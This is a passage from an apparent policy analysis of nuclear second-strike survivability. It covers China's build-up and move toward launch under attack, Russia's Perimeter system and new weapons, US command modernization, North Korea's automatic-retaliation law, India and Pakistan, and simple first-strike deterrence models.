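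| Change | Latest public figures | Threat it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads | About 290 in 2019 and 620 in 2026 | Counterforce strikes and missile defense |
| New silos | 350 built or under construction since 2020 | A nuclear first strike and conventional cruise missiles |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles | Nine brigades with the DF-31A or DF-31AG, and about 28 DF-41 launchers | Accurate strikes on fixed targets |
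| Several warheads per missile | Up to five on the DF-5B and three on the DF-41 | Missile defense |
| Longer-range submarine missiles | Six submarines, changing to the 10,000-kilometer JL-3 | Attacks on land-based missiles, and submarine hunters in the open Pacific |
| Early warning | Probably five satellites by early 2025, plus large radars | A surprise attack on the silos |
| Regional nuclear missiles | About 300 DF-26 launchers, with perhaps 100 nuclear warheads | Limited American nuclear use |

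The number of Chinese warheads is less certain than published estimates suggest. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 from the forces they could observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also estimates 620, but this is not independent confirmation because Kristensen works on SIPRI's estimates too.

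The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although its 2025 report says production slowed in 2024. China has added about 47 warheads a year since 2019. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 85 a year.

China is building 320 silos in three desert fields for solid-fuel missiles, which need no fueling before launch. Another 30 silos in the mountains are for liquid-fuel missiles. The desert fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so they address China's fear of a non-nuclear disarming strike fairly well.

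The silos offer less protection against nuclear weapons. Suppose the United States fired two warheads at each of the 320 desert silos, and each warhead had an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its target. About 13 silos would survive. If only 100 of the 320 silos held missiles, about four missiles would survive.

The attack would still use 640 warheads, about 40 percent of the 1,550 that the United States could deploy under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. An attacker that did not know which silos were empty would have to hit them all, leaving fewer warheads to use against mobile launchers. Silos can therefore help China retaliate even if an attack destroys nearly all of them.

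The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of its missile silos. Commercial satellite images have not shown loading on that scale, though it could have happened between images. In early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. Satellites then photographed covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably to protect them during repairs.

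**Mobile launchers.** China first fielded a road-mobile intercontinental missile in 2006, but it could not reach the continental United States. The DF-31A can reach most of it, and China has doubled the number of launchers in each DF-31A brigade from six to 12. The newer DF-31AG launcher is better at driving off roads, so a nuclear barrage against it would require many more warheads.

Multiple warheads and unusual flight paths could help Chinese weapons get past missile defenses. A missile that survives a first strike and releases five warheads gives an interceptor system five targets instead of one. In 2021 China also tested a rocket that flew around the world before releasing a glider. This kind of weapon could approach from an unexpected direction, so defenses designed for missiles on the shortest path might miss it.

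**Submarines.** China's submarine-launched JL-3 missile can reach the northwestern United States from the Bohai Sea in northern China, but not from the South China Sea, where China bases its missile submarines. To get within range, a submarine would have to sail north before a war or risk being followed on the way. The Pentagon describes China's patrols as nearly continuous, but satellite images from March 8, 2026, showed all six missile submarines in port or at a shipyard, where a surprise attack could have destroyed all of them.

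China is building more of its current ballistic missile submarines while their quieter successor, the Type 096, is delayed. This would be hard to explain if China cared only about whether the submarines could survive an attack, although the newest boats are probably quieter than the first ones.

### Movement toward launch under attack

China could retaliate with far more of its silo-based missiles if it launched them before American warheads arrived. The U.S. Department of Defense says China is working toward this capability, known as "early warning counterstrike." China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. In December 2024, China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. A country that planned to launch its missiles before they were hit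 would need to practice this.

In a 2021 exercise, a Rocket Force battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The commander ordered an immediate launch instead of trying to escape. Reports of the exercise did not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

Even with this equipment, the decision would be rushed. If the alert came four minutes after launch, the missile took 30 minutes to arrive, and a launch order took ten, China's leaders would have about 16 minutes to decide. Waiting for a radar that first detected the warhead 4,000 kilometers from its target would leave them no time, because the warhead would cover that distance in less than ten minutes. They would have to trust the satellites alone or risk losing their own missiles.

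China does not appear to keep its forces ready to do this in peacetime. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it still stores nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles, which cannot be used to retaliate until the warheads are fitted. They think recent purges of senior officers make it unlikely that Xi Jinping, China's leader, would normally hand warheads to the military. American officials have told them privately that Chinese submarines on patrol carry nuclear weapons, but nobody has confirmed this.

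In April 2026 China told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it keeps its forces at a "moderate" level of alert. The Central Military Commission, which Xi heads, would raise the alert level if China came under nuclear threat, and China would strike back if it "suffers a nuclear attack." That wording fits retaliating after an attack lands better than launching on warning, and some Chinese officials have said that launching on warning would violate China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a government could argue that an attack begins when the enemy launches.

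China could keep its peacetime posture and switch to launch under attack during a crisis. Underground sites near two of the silo fields might store warheads, which would speed the switch. China began tunneling at one of these fields, Yumen, in early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues note that the new sensors and higher readiness could also help China disperse its forces early or guide a future missile defense. The evidence shows that China is acquiring the means to launch under attack, but not that it has decided to rely on them.

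### China's own surveillance and AI

China is building the kind of surveillance it fears. According to a U.S. Department of Defense report, China had more than 359 satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018. The report also says China launched 67 more that year and ended it with over 500. The launches don't account for the whole increase, so the higher total probably includes satellites that the lower one leaves out.

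Some of the satellites can automatically detect and track targets. The Chinese military's main operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, calls for AI to process large amounts of data quickly and help commanders find weak points in American forces. China probably also wants to use AI in wargames that test its plans against a simulated American military.

The Pentagon sees China's surveillance satellites mainly as tools for finding aircraft carriers and other conventional forces in the Pacific. They should threaten America's ability to retaliate much less than American satellites threaten China's, because the locations of American silos are already known and submarines at sea are hidden under water. The satellites could still help China target American bombers and submarines at their bases.

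Some of China's other projects could threaten American NC3 more directly. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing jammers for the US military's extremely-high-frequency signals. AEHF satellites use these frequencies for both conventional and nuclear communications, so jamming the signals in a conventional war could incidentally disrupt American NC3.

China is probably also developing jammers against radar satellites, which would help it hide mobile launchers as well as conventional forces. A hacking operation called Volt Typhoon has broken into critical American infrastructure. The Pentagon thinks the operation is meant to disrupt mobilization and weaken support for Taiwan in a war.

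Many in Washington see China's nuclear build-up as a break with its past restraint. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) lists China's new combination of land, sea and air forces among the changes that caused alarm. In 2025 General Cotton of US Strategic Command said, "China has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made" (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*).

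Cotton's statement is wrong about older estimates. American agencies overestimated the growth of China's arsenal for decades before underestimating its eventual expansion. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it predicted more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s.

There is no evidence that China is about to match the American arsenal. The Pentagon's highest forecast, which it has since dropped from its reports, was 1,500 warheads by 2035, less than half the current American stockpile. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that widening gaps in perception between the two countries shape their relationship more than deliberate strategy does. This is plausible, since each country cites the other's weapons to justify its own.

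### Does fear for retaliation explain the build-up?

Fravel and colleagues found limited evidence that China's nuclear strategy has changed. They think China is changing its forces to protect its second strike, partly by relying on cyber, electronic and anti-satellite weapons that could disrupt American missile defenses. Zhang also considers survivability the main motive. In *Raising the Minimum*, Goldstein (2022) points to missile defense, American nuclear doctrine and the sharp decline in US-China relations.

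Other explanations stress status, political leverage or regional war. Kakihara (2026) distinguishes several views, including one that China wants a nuclear shield for conventional operations. For example, a strong nuclear force might discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. The U.S. Department of Defense thinks Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to do this as well as to deter nuclear attack.

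American weapons alone cannot easily explain why China built hundreds of missile silos when it did. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) pointed out that China had worried about missile defense and precision weapons for decades, while its leaders gave other goals priority. Something else must have changed to prompt the construction.

Zhang argues that China expanded its nuclear force because it came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and that it settled the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. If Zhang is right, China may have been making that decision at about the time Cunningham and Fravel predicted only modest growth. But Xi came to power in late 2012, at almost the same time as the change in adversary, so it is hard to separate their effects using public evidence.

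In 2015 and 2016, AI-assisted surveillance was at an early stage and Golden Dome was almost a decade away. Neither is likely to have caused China's original decision to build up, though both could encourage China to continue. The build-up is therefore fairly good evidence that fear of counterforce and missile defense affects procurement, but weak evidence that fear of AI does.

Most of what China has chosen to build fits a concern for ensuring that its nuclear forces can survive an attack. In 2018 and 2019, before outsiders discovered the silo fields, experts associated with a Rocket Force university published papers on how to protect land-based missiles. Some preferred mobile launchers, while others wanted a mix that included silos. Missiles with multiple warheads and early-warning satellites also fit this concern.

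China has perhaps 20 H-6N bombers assigned to carry a nuclear ballistic missile. They lack the range to attack the continental United States, so the need to retaliate against it does not explain them well. China may want the same three types of force as the other great powers, or more regional options. It displayed the bombers' missile at a parade in 2025. But it has barely acknowledged the silo fields, the largest part of the build-up, which would be strange if status were the main goal.

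The DF-26 is the hardest case because it could serve almost any of these purposes. The Pentagon says China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and that the DF-26 would suit them well. China might want such weapons to answer a limited American nuclear strike without attacking American cities, or to start a limited nuclear war. Most DF-26 launchers probably have conventional missions, but even a few nuclear ones could serve either purpose.

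Evidence about how China plans to use its weapons would help more than another count of missiles:

- **Survivability:** Internal documents that derive the number of missiles from how many would survive an American attack and get past missile defenses.
- **A nuclear shield:** Joint planning of nuclear and conventional operations, or nuclear alerts timed to moves against Taiwan.
- **Limited nuclear war:** Exercises in which China uses nuclear weapons first, or the release of warheads to DF-26 brigades early in a conventional war.
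- **Status or political leverage:** Orders to match other powers' weapons even when military planners see little use for them, or offers to limit the arsenal in return for political concessions.

Zhao (2024) writes in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials increasingly say China and the United States should stabilize their political relationship before they address nuclear issues. This suggests that the officials see the nuclear dispute as partly political. But it could also be an excuse to avoid discussing weapons they consider necessary for survival.

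The size at which China's arsenal stops growing would also be evidence of its motives. A country that wanted only a secure second strike should slow down once it had one, unless its opponent's capabilities kept improving. If China kept building well beyond 1,000 warheads while American missile defenses and counterforce weapons stayed roughly the same, the survivability explanation would look much weaker. Golden Dome makes this test harder to apply because it gives China a new reason to keep building.

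New production of fissile material could be an early sign of a much larger Chinese arsenal, since Kristensen and colleagues estimate that existing stocks are probably enough for about 1,000 warheads. Zhang thinks the supply of fissile material constrains China less than many people assume. China is building two reactors that by some estimates could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. It says they are for civilian use, but it has not reported its stock of separated civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

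## How Russia, the United States, North Korea, India and Pakistan have responded

China has responded to threats to its ability to retaliate mostly by building more weapons. Russia and the United States already have large arsenals, and both have worked to make sure that a launch order would get through after an attack. North Korea has announced that it will fire automatically if an attack endangers its nuclear command. India and Pakistan have made smaller changes.

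| Response | Russia | United States | North Korea | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide better | Lasers that may blind satellites, scattered bombers | New missile submarines | Launches from trains and under water | Submarines, rail launcher | Submarine-launched cruise missile tested |
| Add weapons | Mostly replacing old ones | Replacing old ones, some additions planned | Expanding | Expanding slowly | Little recent growth |
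| Harden or duplicate command | Perimeter, bunkers | New aircraft and satellites | New control system announced in 2023 | Alternate chains of command | New strategic command in 2025 |
| Launch sooner | Doctrine permits launch on warning | Keeps the option | Law permits firing first | Missiles in sealed canisters | No known change |
| Delegate or automate | Perimeter | Predelegation in the Cold War | Automatic retaliation in 2022 law | Unknown | Unknown |
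| Threaten nuclear use over attacks on command | Yes | Yes, in 2018 | Yes | No | Not specifically |

### Perimeter, step by step

Perimeter is a Soviet-built backup system for ordering retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off. It went on duty in 1985, according to an obituary in West Hawaii Today (2012) of Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped to perfect it. Its central part is the command missile, a rocket that carries a radio transmitter and broadcasts launch orders as it flies. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how the Soviet command system would have used it:

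1. The early-warning system reports a possible attack, and the duty officer at the General Staff connects the national leaders in a secure conference call.
2. If the leaders agree, they send a "preliminary command" from their nuclear briefcases. In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command makes it able to. It does not order a launch.
3. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders can then order a launch or decide against one.
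4. If a reserve command post detects nuclear explosions and establishes that both the leaders and the General Staff's main post are gone, it can issue the order instead.
5. Command missiles take off and send the order directly to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

The dispute is about the fourth step. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), which drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, describes the General Staff sending part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, where a small team carries out only mechanical procedures. If the station's instruments detect nuclear explosions and a break in contact with the General Staff, they assemble a launch order and send it to command missiles as far as 600 miles away. The nuclear missiles then fire without any action by their crews. RAND also describes the system as automated and able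 to launch without commands from national leaders.

Blair's best evidence is an exercise on November 13, 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The first, a command missile, relayed a launch order to an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence that the last step, launching the missile, worked without crews, but it doesn't show whether a person or a machine would have decided to launch in a war.

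Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss a fully automatic mode for the command system. The plan was to switch it on during a crisis and tell the opponent, who would then see no point in killing the Soviet leaders. According to the documents, too few of the leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated that way. Someone would still have had to judge the situation before ordering a launch, though Podvig says the reserve post's degree of autonomy is unknown. Yarynich's obituary calls the system "partially automatic", which fits Podvig's account better than Blair's. The fully automatic version therefore looks unlikely for the Soviet period. Much less public evidence exists on how the system works today.

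Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. Yarynich and another Soviet insider told *Wired* that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own leaders, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. If 300 warheads would survive an attack, but there was only a 20 percent chance that anyone could still order their launch, waiting would leave an average of 60 usable warheads. A backup that raised the chance to 90 percent would raise the average to 270, so leaders who doubted a warning would have less reason to launch immediately.

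The United States dealt with the same problem by predelegation, giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Blair (2014) describes declassified documents in which successive presidents gave such authority to senior and mid-level generals and admirals. Soviet leaders rejected predelegation because their political system depended on central control. If Podvig is right about Perimeter, though, the Soviet system still included a form of predelegation, because the preliminary command gave officers at a reserve post temporary authority to fire if certain conditions were met.

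Russia still maintains Perimeter. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the missile division at Yurya recently replaced its old command missiles with a new type, the Sirena-M. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a report in which Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, discusses the system's modernization. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin wanted officials to keep upgrading nuclear command "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was. Direct evidence shows that fear of decapitation led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. The same motive for the recent upgrades is an inference, because Russia also had to replace aging equipment.

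### Russian weapons meant to get past defenses

In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons that he said American defenses could not stop. Some are now in service, but others are years late.

| Weapon | How it is meant to avoid defenses | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard, a glider that an intercontinental missile carries | Maneuvers on its way to the target | One regiment equipped by 2021. A second reportedly followed in 2023, but construction was still going on in March 2026 |
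| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low and takes indirect routes | Long test flight in October 2025, signs of another test in August 2026, launch site unfinished in March |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels under water | Tested in October 2025, not believed operational in March 2026, delivery planned for 2027 |
| Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile | Can fly over the South Pole | Successful test in May 2026, possibly entering service in November |

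In November 2025 Putin announced that Burevestnik and Poseidon were ready for deployment (Cole, 2026, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*). But in May 2026 he told officials that work on both was "in the final stage", TASS reported, so the earlier announcement was evidently premature. At least 13 tests of Burevestnik from 2016 to before October 2025 produced only two partial successes, and a 2019 accident in the program killed at least five people. In August 2026 both of Russia's aircraft for tracking test missiles arrived at an Arctic airfield, which The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) describes as a possible sign of another test.

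Sarmat has also had repeated test failures. According to Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, the May 2026 flight was only its second confirmed full success, after at least three failures since its first success in April 2022. One failure badly damaged the test silo. Cole reports that satellite images from November 2026 show activity around a silo in Siberia, which may mean that the missile is entering service.

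Burevestnik and Poseidon would be poor weapons for a surprise attack because they are slow. Russia's chief of the General Staff said that Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours in its October 2025 test, which is roughly the speed of an airliner. A country that only wants to retaliate can accept that delay, so the low speed supports Russia's claim that it built these weapons for a second strike.

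Burevestnik, Avangard and Poseidon do little to help Russian forces survive a first strike. Burevestnik's suspected launch site has nine fixed pads next to a known warhead store. Avangard sits in silos, and only a few submarines will carry Poseidon. In the retaliation formula, these weapons mostly raise p, the share of launched warheads that gets past defenses.

For 25 years, Putin has cited missile defense as Russia's motive for developing new weapons. The Carnegie Endowment notes that in 2001, when the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defenses, Putin warned that Russia would respond with non-ballistic weapons. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* quotes Putin saying in September 2025 that Golden Dome's space-based interceptors "could nullify" Russia's efforts to maintain the strategic balance. The 2001 warning is valuable evidence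 of this motive because Putin gave it long before he had new weapons to justify.

But Russia does not need these weapons against existing defenses. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 1,600 warheads deployed on land-based and submarine-launched missiles. If a first strike prevented Russia from using 90 percent of them, 160 would remain, and the United States has only 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against intercontinental missiles. The new weapons make more sense as a precaution against a much larger future defense. Kristensen and colleagues also cite prestige, parity with the United States and weak conventional forces as motives for Russia's nuclear modernization.

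Russia has taken fewer steps that are clearly responses to better surveillance. At least five of its mobile intercontinental missile divisions have a laser called Peresvet, which is officially meant to cover the launchers' movements and may do so by blinding satellites. In 2023 the commander of the missile forces said a stealthier mobile missile was in development, but he did not mention it in the next two annual interviews.

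Russia's dispersal of its bombers is much more clearly a response to Ukrainian drones. After 2022, Russia moved most of the bombers away from Engels, a base near Ukraine. After the drone attack of June 2025, it stopped sending its Tu-160s to Belaya in Siberia and scattered them among other bases.

### Threats to answer attacks on command with nuclear weapons

Under its 2020 doctrine, Russia might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked critical government or military sites in a way that would undermine a nuclear response. The 2024 version keeps this condition but refers to actions "affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure". This part of the doctrine changed little. The official English translation of the 2020 version says "attack", but the Russian word, *vozdeistviye*, is closer to "action upon" and could include hacking or jamming.

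Other parts of the doctrine changed more. Under the 2020 version, Russia would consider nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the Russian state. The 2024 version changed this condition to a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Both versions allow nuclear use after reliable data on a ballistic missile attack, and the 2024 version adds the mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross Russia's border.

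Podvig reads these provisions as permitting a launch based on sensor data alone, but thinks their purpose may be to make an attacker less certain. The Soviet Union considered such a launch very risky. In the early 1980s it began preparing to fire while an attack was under way, but still planned to wait for the first nuclear explosions. It hardened its forces so that a missile could launch even after warheads had hit neighboring silos. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig argues that the reasons for waiting have not changed.

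Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine struck its warning radars in 2024 or its bombers in 2025. Its doctrine permits nuclear use but does not require it, and Russian leaders may have judged that neither attack threatened their ability to retaliate. The doctrine's provision on attacks that would disrupt retaliation is direct evidence that Russia worries about its second strike. The broader changes to the doctrine in 2024 probably had more to do with the war in Ukraine, since Kristensen and colleagues think Russia uses nuclear signals mainly to keep NATO out of that war.

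The United States made a similar threat in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. It said the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, and the systems that warn of and assess attacks.

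The 2022 review dropped this list and said instead that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", without specifying attacks on NC3. This wording could still cover the 2018 threat, but the threat is no longer explicit.

The 2018 review was explicit about the motive in this case, saying that both aging equipment and new threats, especially in space and cyberspace, were endangering the command system. It did not base the threat of nuclear use on AI.

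It is hard to believe that a president would answer the jamming of one satellite with a nuclear strike. The threat of nuclear retaliation is more credible against an attack that disables much of the warning system at once, but it does little to prevent incidental attacks. A commander who bombs a ground station to weaken conventional operations may not know that it also serves nuclear forces.

### Rebuilding American warning and command

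The United States has tried to protect its command system for decades. Hays describes surprise evacuation drills at the White House under President Carter, which exposed serious weaknesses in plans for getting leaders to safety. The country then invested in a hardened radio network, the Milstar communications satellites, and airborne and mobile command posts. By the early 1980s, official policy required nuclear command to keep working through a long nuclear war.

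Much of that generation of equipment is now due for replacement:

- **Warning satellites:** The Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared program will replace the current infrared satellites. In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that the first launch had slipped to 2026 at the earliest.
- **Communications satellites:** In July 2025 Boeing won a $2.8 billion contract for the first two Evolved Strategic Satcom satellites, which will take over nuclear communications from the AEHF satellites. The first delivery is due in 2031.
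- **The president's airborne command post:** Sierra Nevada Corporation won a $13 billion contract in 2024 to replace the E-4B with modified Boeing 747-8s. The work is due to run until 2036.
- **Radio links to submarines:** Northrop Grumman won a $3.5 billion contract in December 2024 for the E-130J, which will take over the E-6B's job of sending orders to submarines.

In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office projected that nuclear command, communications and early warning would cost $117 billion over ten years. The current projection is $154 billion, about 32 percent higher, partly because it covers later years, when more of the new equipment would be in production.

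The United States has also had trouble replacing the command network for its land-based missiles. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the new missile, Sentinel, would cost $141 billion, 81 percent more than it had expected in 2020. It attributed most of the increase to the launch sites and the network that connects them, and expected a delay of several years.

Organization is a further weakness. The head of US Strategic Command has led the NC3 effort since 2018, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities are still split among other organizations. The split matters because a new satellite is of little use until its ground stations and the receivers on aircraft and submarines are also ready.

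Concern about losing the ability to retaliate is a documented motive for this program, but the United States would have had to replace much of the equipment anyway, including the E-4B, which has been flying since the 1970s. Hays sees AI as both a major opportunity and a major challenge for the new system, but does not present it as the reason for building it.

### North Korea's promise of automatic retaliation

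In September 2022, North Korea passed a law putting its nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. If an attack endangers the system that commands these forces, the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The strike would target the hostile forces, including their command and the place from which the attack came.

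The law also permits North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on its leaders or its nuclear command is imminent.

A small force with one leader is especially exposed to decapitation. Suppose an attacker has a 60 percent chance of killing any one person authorized to order retaliation. If only one person is authorized, there is a 40 percent chance that this person survives to give the order. If three people are authorized and stay in separate places, the chance that at least one survives is about 78 percent. But a dictator has reason not to share this authority, because a deputy could use it in a coup.

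North Korea is also vulnerable because it has no known warning satellites, and a missile from South Korea could reach Pyongyang within minutes. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. An attacker might therefore be able to destroy most of them while the surviving forces waited for a launch order.

North Korea's law is meant to convince an attacker that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. But no law can guarantee that officers would fire after Kim's death, when surrender might save their lives. Kim could reduce that doubt by giving them firm orders in advance, which would mean trusting them with the weapons, or by building an automatic system. North Korea has not revealed which method it uses, if either.

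Both methods could turn a communications breakdown into a nuclear launch. If a missile unit had a 1 percent chance each day of mistaking a failed radio link for an attack on the leadership, the chance of at least one such mistake in a 30-day crisis would be about 26 percent. A well-designed system would require more evidence than lost contact, such as nuclear explosions. But the attack North Korea fears might use only conventional weapons.

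In 2023 North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution. State media also announced a nuclear weapons management system called Haekbangasoe, or "nuclear trigger", and reported its use in a rocket drill in April 2024. The drill suggests that Kim Jong Un wants tighter central control, but no public details show whether the system can act without him.

North Korea has also made its weapons harder to find. It launched missiles from a train in 2021 and from under a reservoir in 2022. In 2023 it tested its first solid-fuel intercontinental missile, which can spend less time in the open before launch.

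The law repeatedly refers to attacks on the leadership and nuclear command, which is strong evidence that fear of decapitation drove this policy. South Korea had announced in 2016 that it would target the North's leaders if the North used nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who took office four months before the law passed, gave that plan new prominence. There is no comparable evidence that North Korea was responding to AI. The law fits Horowitz's prediction that vulnerable states will take more risks with automation, but it is not evidence that North Korea has automated anything.

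### India and Pakistan after May 2025

SIPRI estimated in 2025 that India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170. Both countries have changed their forces since their four-day conflict in May 2025, but most of the nuclear changes continue older programs.

India had two ballistic missile submarines at the time of the conflict. In December 2025 its navy chief said that a third, *Aridhaman*, was in the final stage of trials. That month India also tested the K-4 missile from a submarine. Its range of about 3,500 kilometers means it could reach all of Pakistan and much of China from the Bay of Bengal, while the older K-15 has a range of about 750 kilometers. A third submarine would make it easier to keep one at sea while the others are in port.

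In September 2025 India launched an Agni-Prime missile from a railcar. Defense Minister Rajnath Singh said the launcher offered "a short reaction time with reduced visibility". A missile train could hide among ordinary trains and in tunnels, but it can't leave the tracks, which limits the area an attacker has to search.

India's Agni-Prime missile travels in a sealed canister that protects it and keeps it ready to fire. The canister makes it practical to store the missile with its warhead fitted, whereas India traditionally kept the two apart. SIPRI thinks India may be moving toward keeping some warheads on their launchers in peacetime, which would save time after an order to retaliate. India has not confirmed this change.

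India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on surviving an attack. When it published its doctrine in 2003, the government said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities". Preserving the ability to retaliate is therefore a well-documented motive for India's nuclear forces in general. But India began its submarine program decades before the May 2025 conflict, and there is no public evidence that the conflict changed its nuclear plans.

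Pakistan made the larger change in command. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 gave its army chief a second post as head of all the armed forces. It also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister fills this post with an army officer on the army chief's recommendation. Shorter lines of authority could help an order get through in a crisis, but concentrating power in one service could also reduce the number of people an attacker would need to target.

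Pakistan's government said the reform would improve coordination in modern war, while critics saw it as a way to entrench the army chief, Asim Munir. India's strike near the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear organization gave Pakistan a reason to worry about its nuclear command, but it is only an inference that this worry led to the reform.

In August 2025, only three months after its conflict with India, Pakistan also announced an Army Rocket Force for conventional missiles. The force would give Pakistan more ways to answer an Indian attack without nuclear weapons. Its purpose seems to be fighting a limited war, since conventional missiles do little to protect the nuclear arsenal.

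Pakistan took its clearest step toward a safer second strike in 2017, when it tested the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile with a range of 450 kilometers. The military said the missile would provide "a credible second strike capability". Pakistan is buying eight Chinese-designed submarines that might carry it, though it has not confirmed this. The submarines run on diesel and batteries, so they cannot stay hidden as long as nuclear-powered boats, and the missile's short range would force them to operate fairly close to India's coast.

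## How these responses affect strategic stability

A government that fears losing its second-strike capability can hide its weapons, build more of them or prepare to launch them sooner. Its opponent may mistake these steps for preparations to attack and take precautions of its own, which then seem to justify the original fear.

### How precautions feed on each other

If country A launched hundreds of radar satellites, mainly to watch conventional forces, country B might worry that A could now find B's mobile launchers. In the next crisis, B might send the launchers out of their garrisons earlier than usual and fit them with warheads that it normally stores elsewhere. A's satellites would detect this. Because an attack would begin with the same movements, A's analysts couldn't be sure that B was only being careful, and A might put its bombers on alert. The alert would then look to B like evidence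 that A had been planning a strike all along.

Trinkunas and Lin add that a threatened state, B, might buy weapons that could destroy the nuclear forces of its opponent, A, in a first strike. A would then fear for its own second strike, as B did. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, quote a 1987 warning by Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, that superpowers could fear so much for their command systems that they "take seriously the need to strike first."

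Such a loop can also stop on its own. If A adds 100 warheads and each country responds to the other's increase by adding half as many, B adds 50, A adds another 25, and the additions keep shrinking until A has added about 133 warheads in total and B about 67. If each country instead added 20 percent more than the other had, the additions would keep growing and the race would not stop on its own.

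### When striking first starts to look better

Fear leads to a deliberate attack only if attacking looks better than waiting. A version of Schelling's model of surprise attack that counts only losses gives a simple threshold. Take a country that expects to lose 60 if it strikes first, because some of its opponent's weapons would survive and retaliate, and 100 if its opponent strikes first. If it waits, it loses 100 should the attack come and nothing otherwise. Striking first looks better when

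p > (loss if striking first) / (loss if struck first)

where p is the chance, in its leaders' eyes, that the opponent will attack. With losses of 60 and 100, the threshold is 60 percent. If better tracking cut the first loss to 20, the threshold would fall to 20 percent.

Missile defense lowers the threshold further, even if it works equally well whoever strikes first. If it prevented 10 units of loss in either case, the losses would fall to 10 and 90, and the threshold would be about 11 percent.

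It is therefore mainly the stronger country that is tempted to strike first. A weak country that could destroy few of its opponent's weapons might lose 95 by striking first and 100 by being struck first. Striking first would reduce its expected losses only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 95 percent, so even a badly frightened government would gain little by attacking.

The weaker country's precautions can still affect the stronger country's choice. Suppose striking first looks better than waiting to the stronger country once it puts the chance of being attacked above a threshold of 20 percent, and its current estimate is 10 percent. The weaker country disperses its launchers, which raises that estimate to 25 percent. But if dispersal also made the stronger country expect a loss of 50 from striking first, instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 50 percent and waiting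 would still look better. Whether a precaution makes a crisis safer depends on whether it raises the estimate or the threshold more.

The model gives leaders only two choices, striking or waiting, but they can also negotiate, go on alert or fight with conventional weapons. It leaves out moral objections to nuclear use and the harm that waiting does to a government losing a conventional war. It also treats the losses as known. If leaders thought there was a 10 percent chance that their tracking system would fail and leave them with the full loss of 100, the expected loss from a strike would rise from 20 to 28, and the threshold would rise to 28 percent.

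Leaders may not make this kind of calculation. Trinkunas and Lin cite research showing that people under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts and often become overconfident as a result. An overconfident leader might estimate the losses from a strike at 20 when they would really be 60.

### The minutes available for a launch under attack

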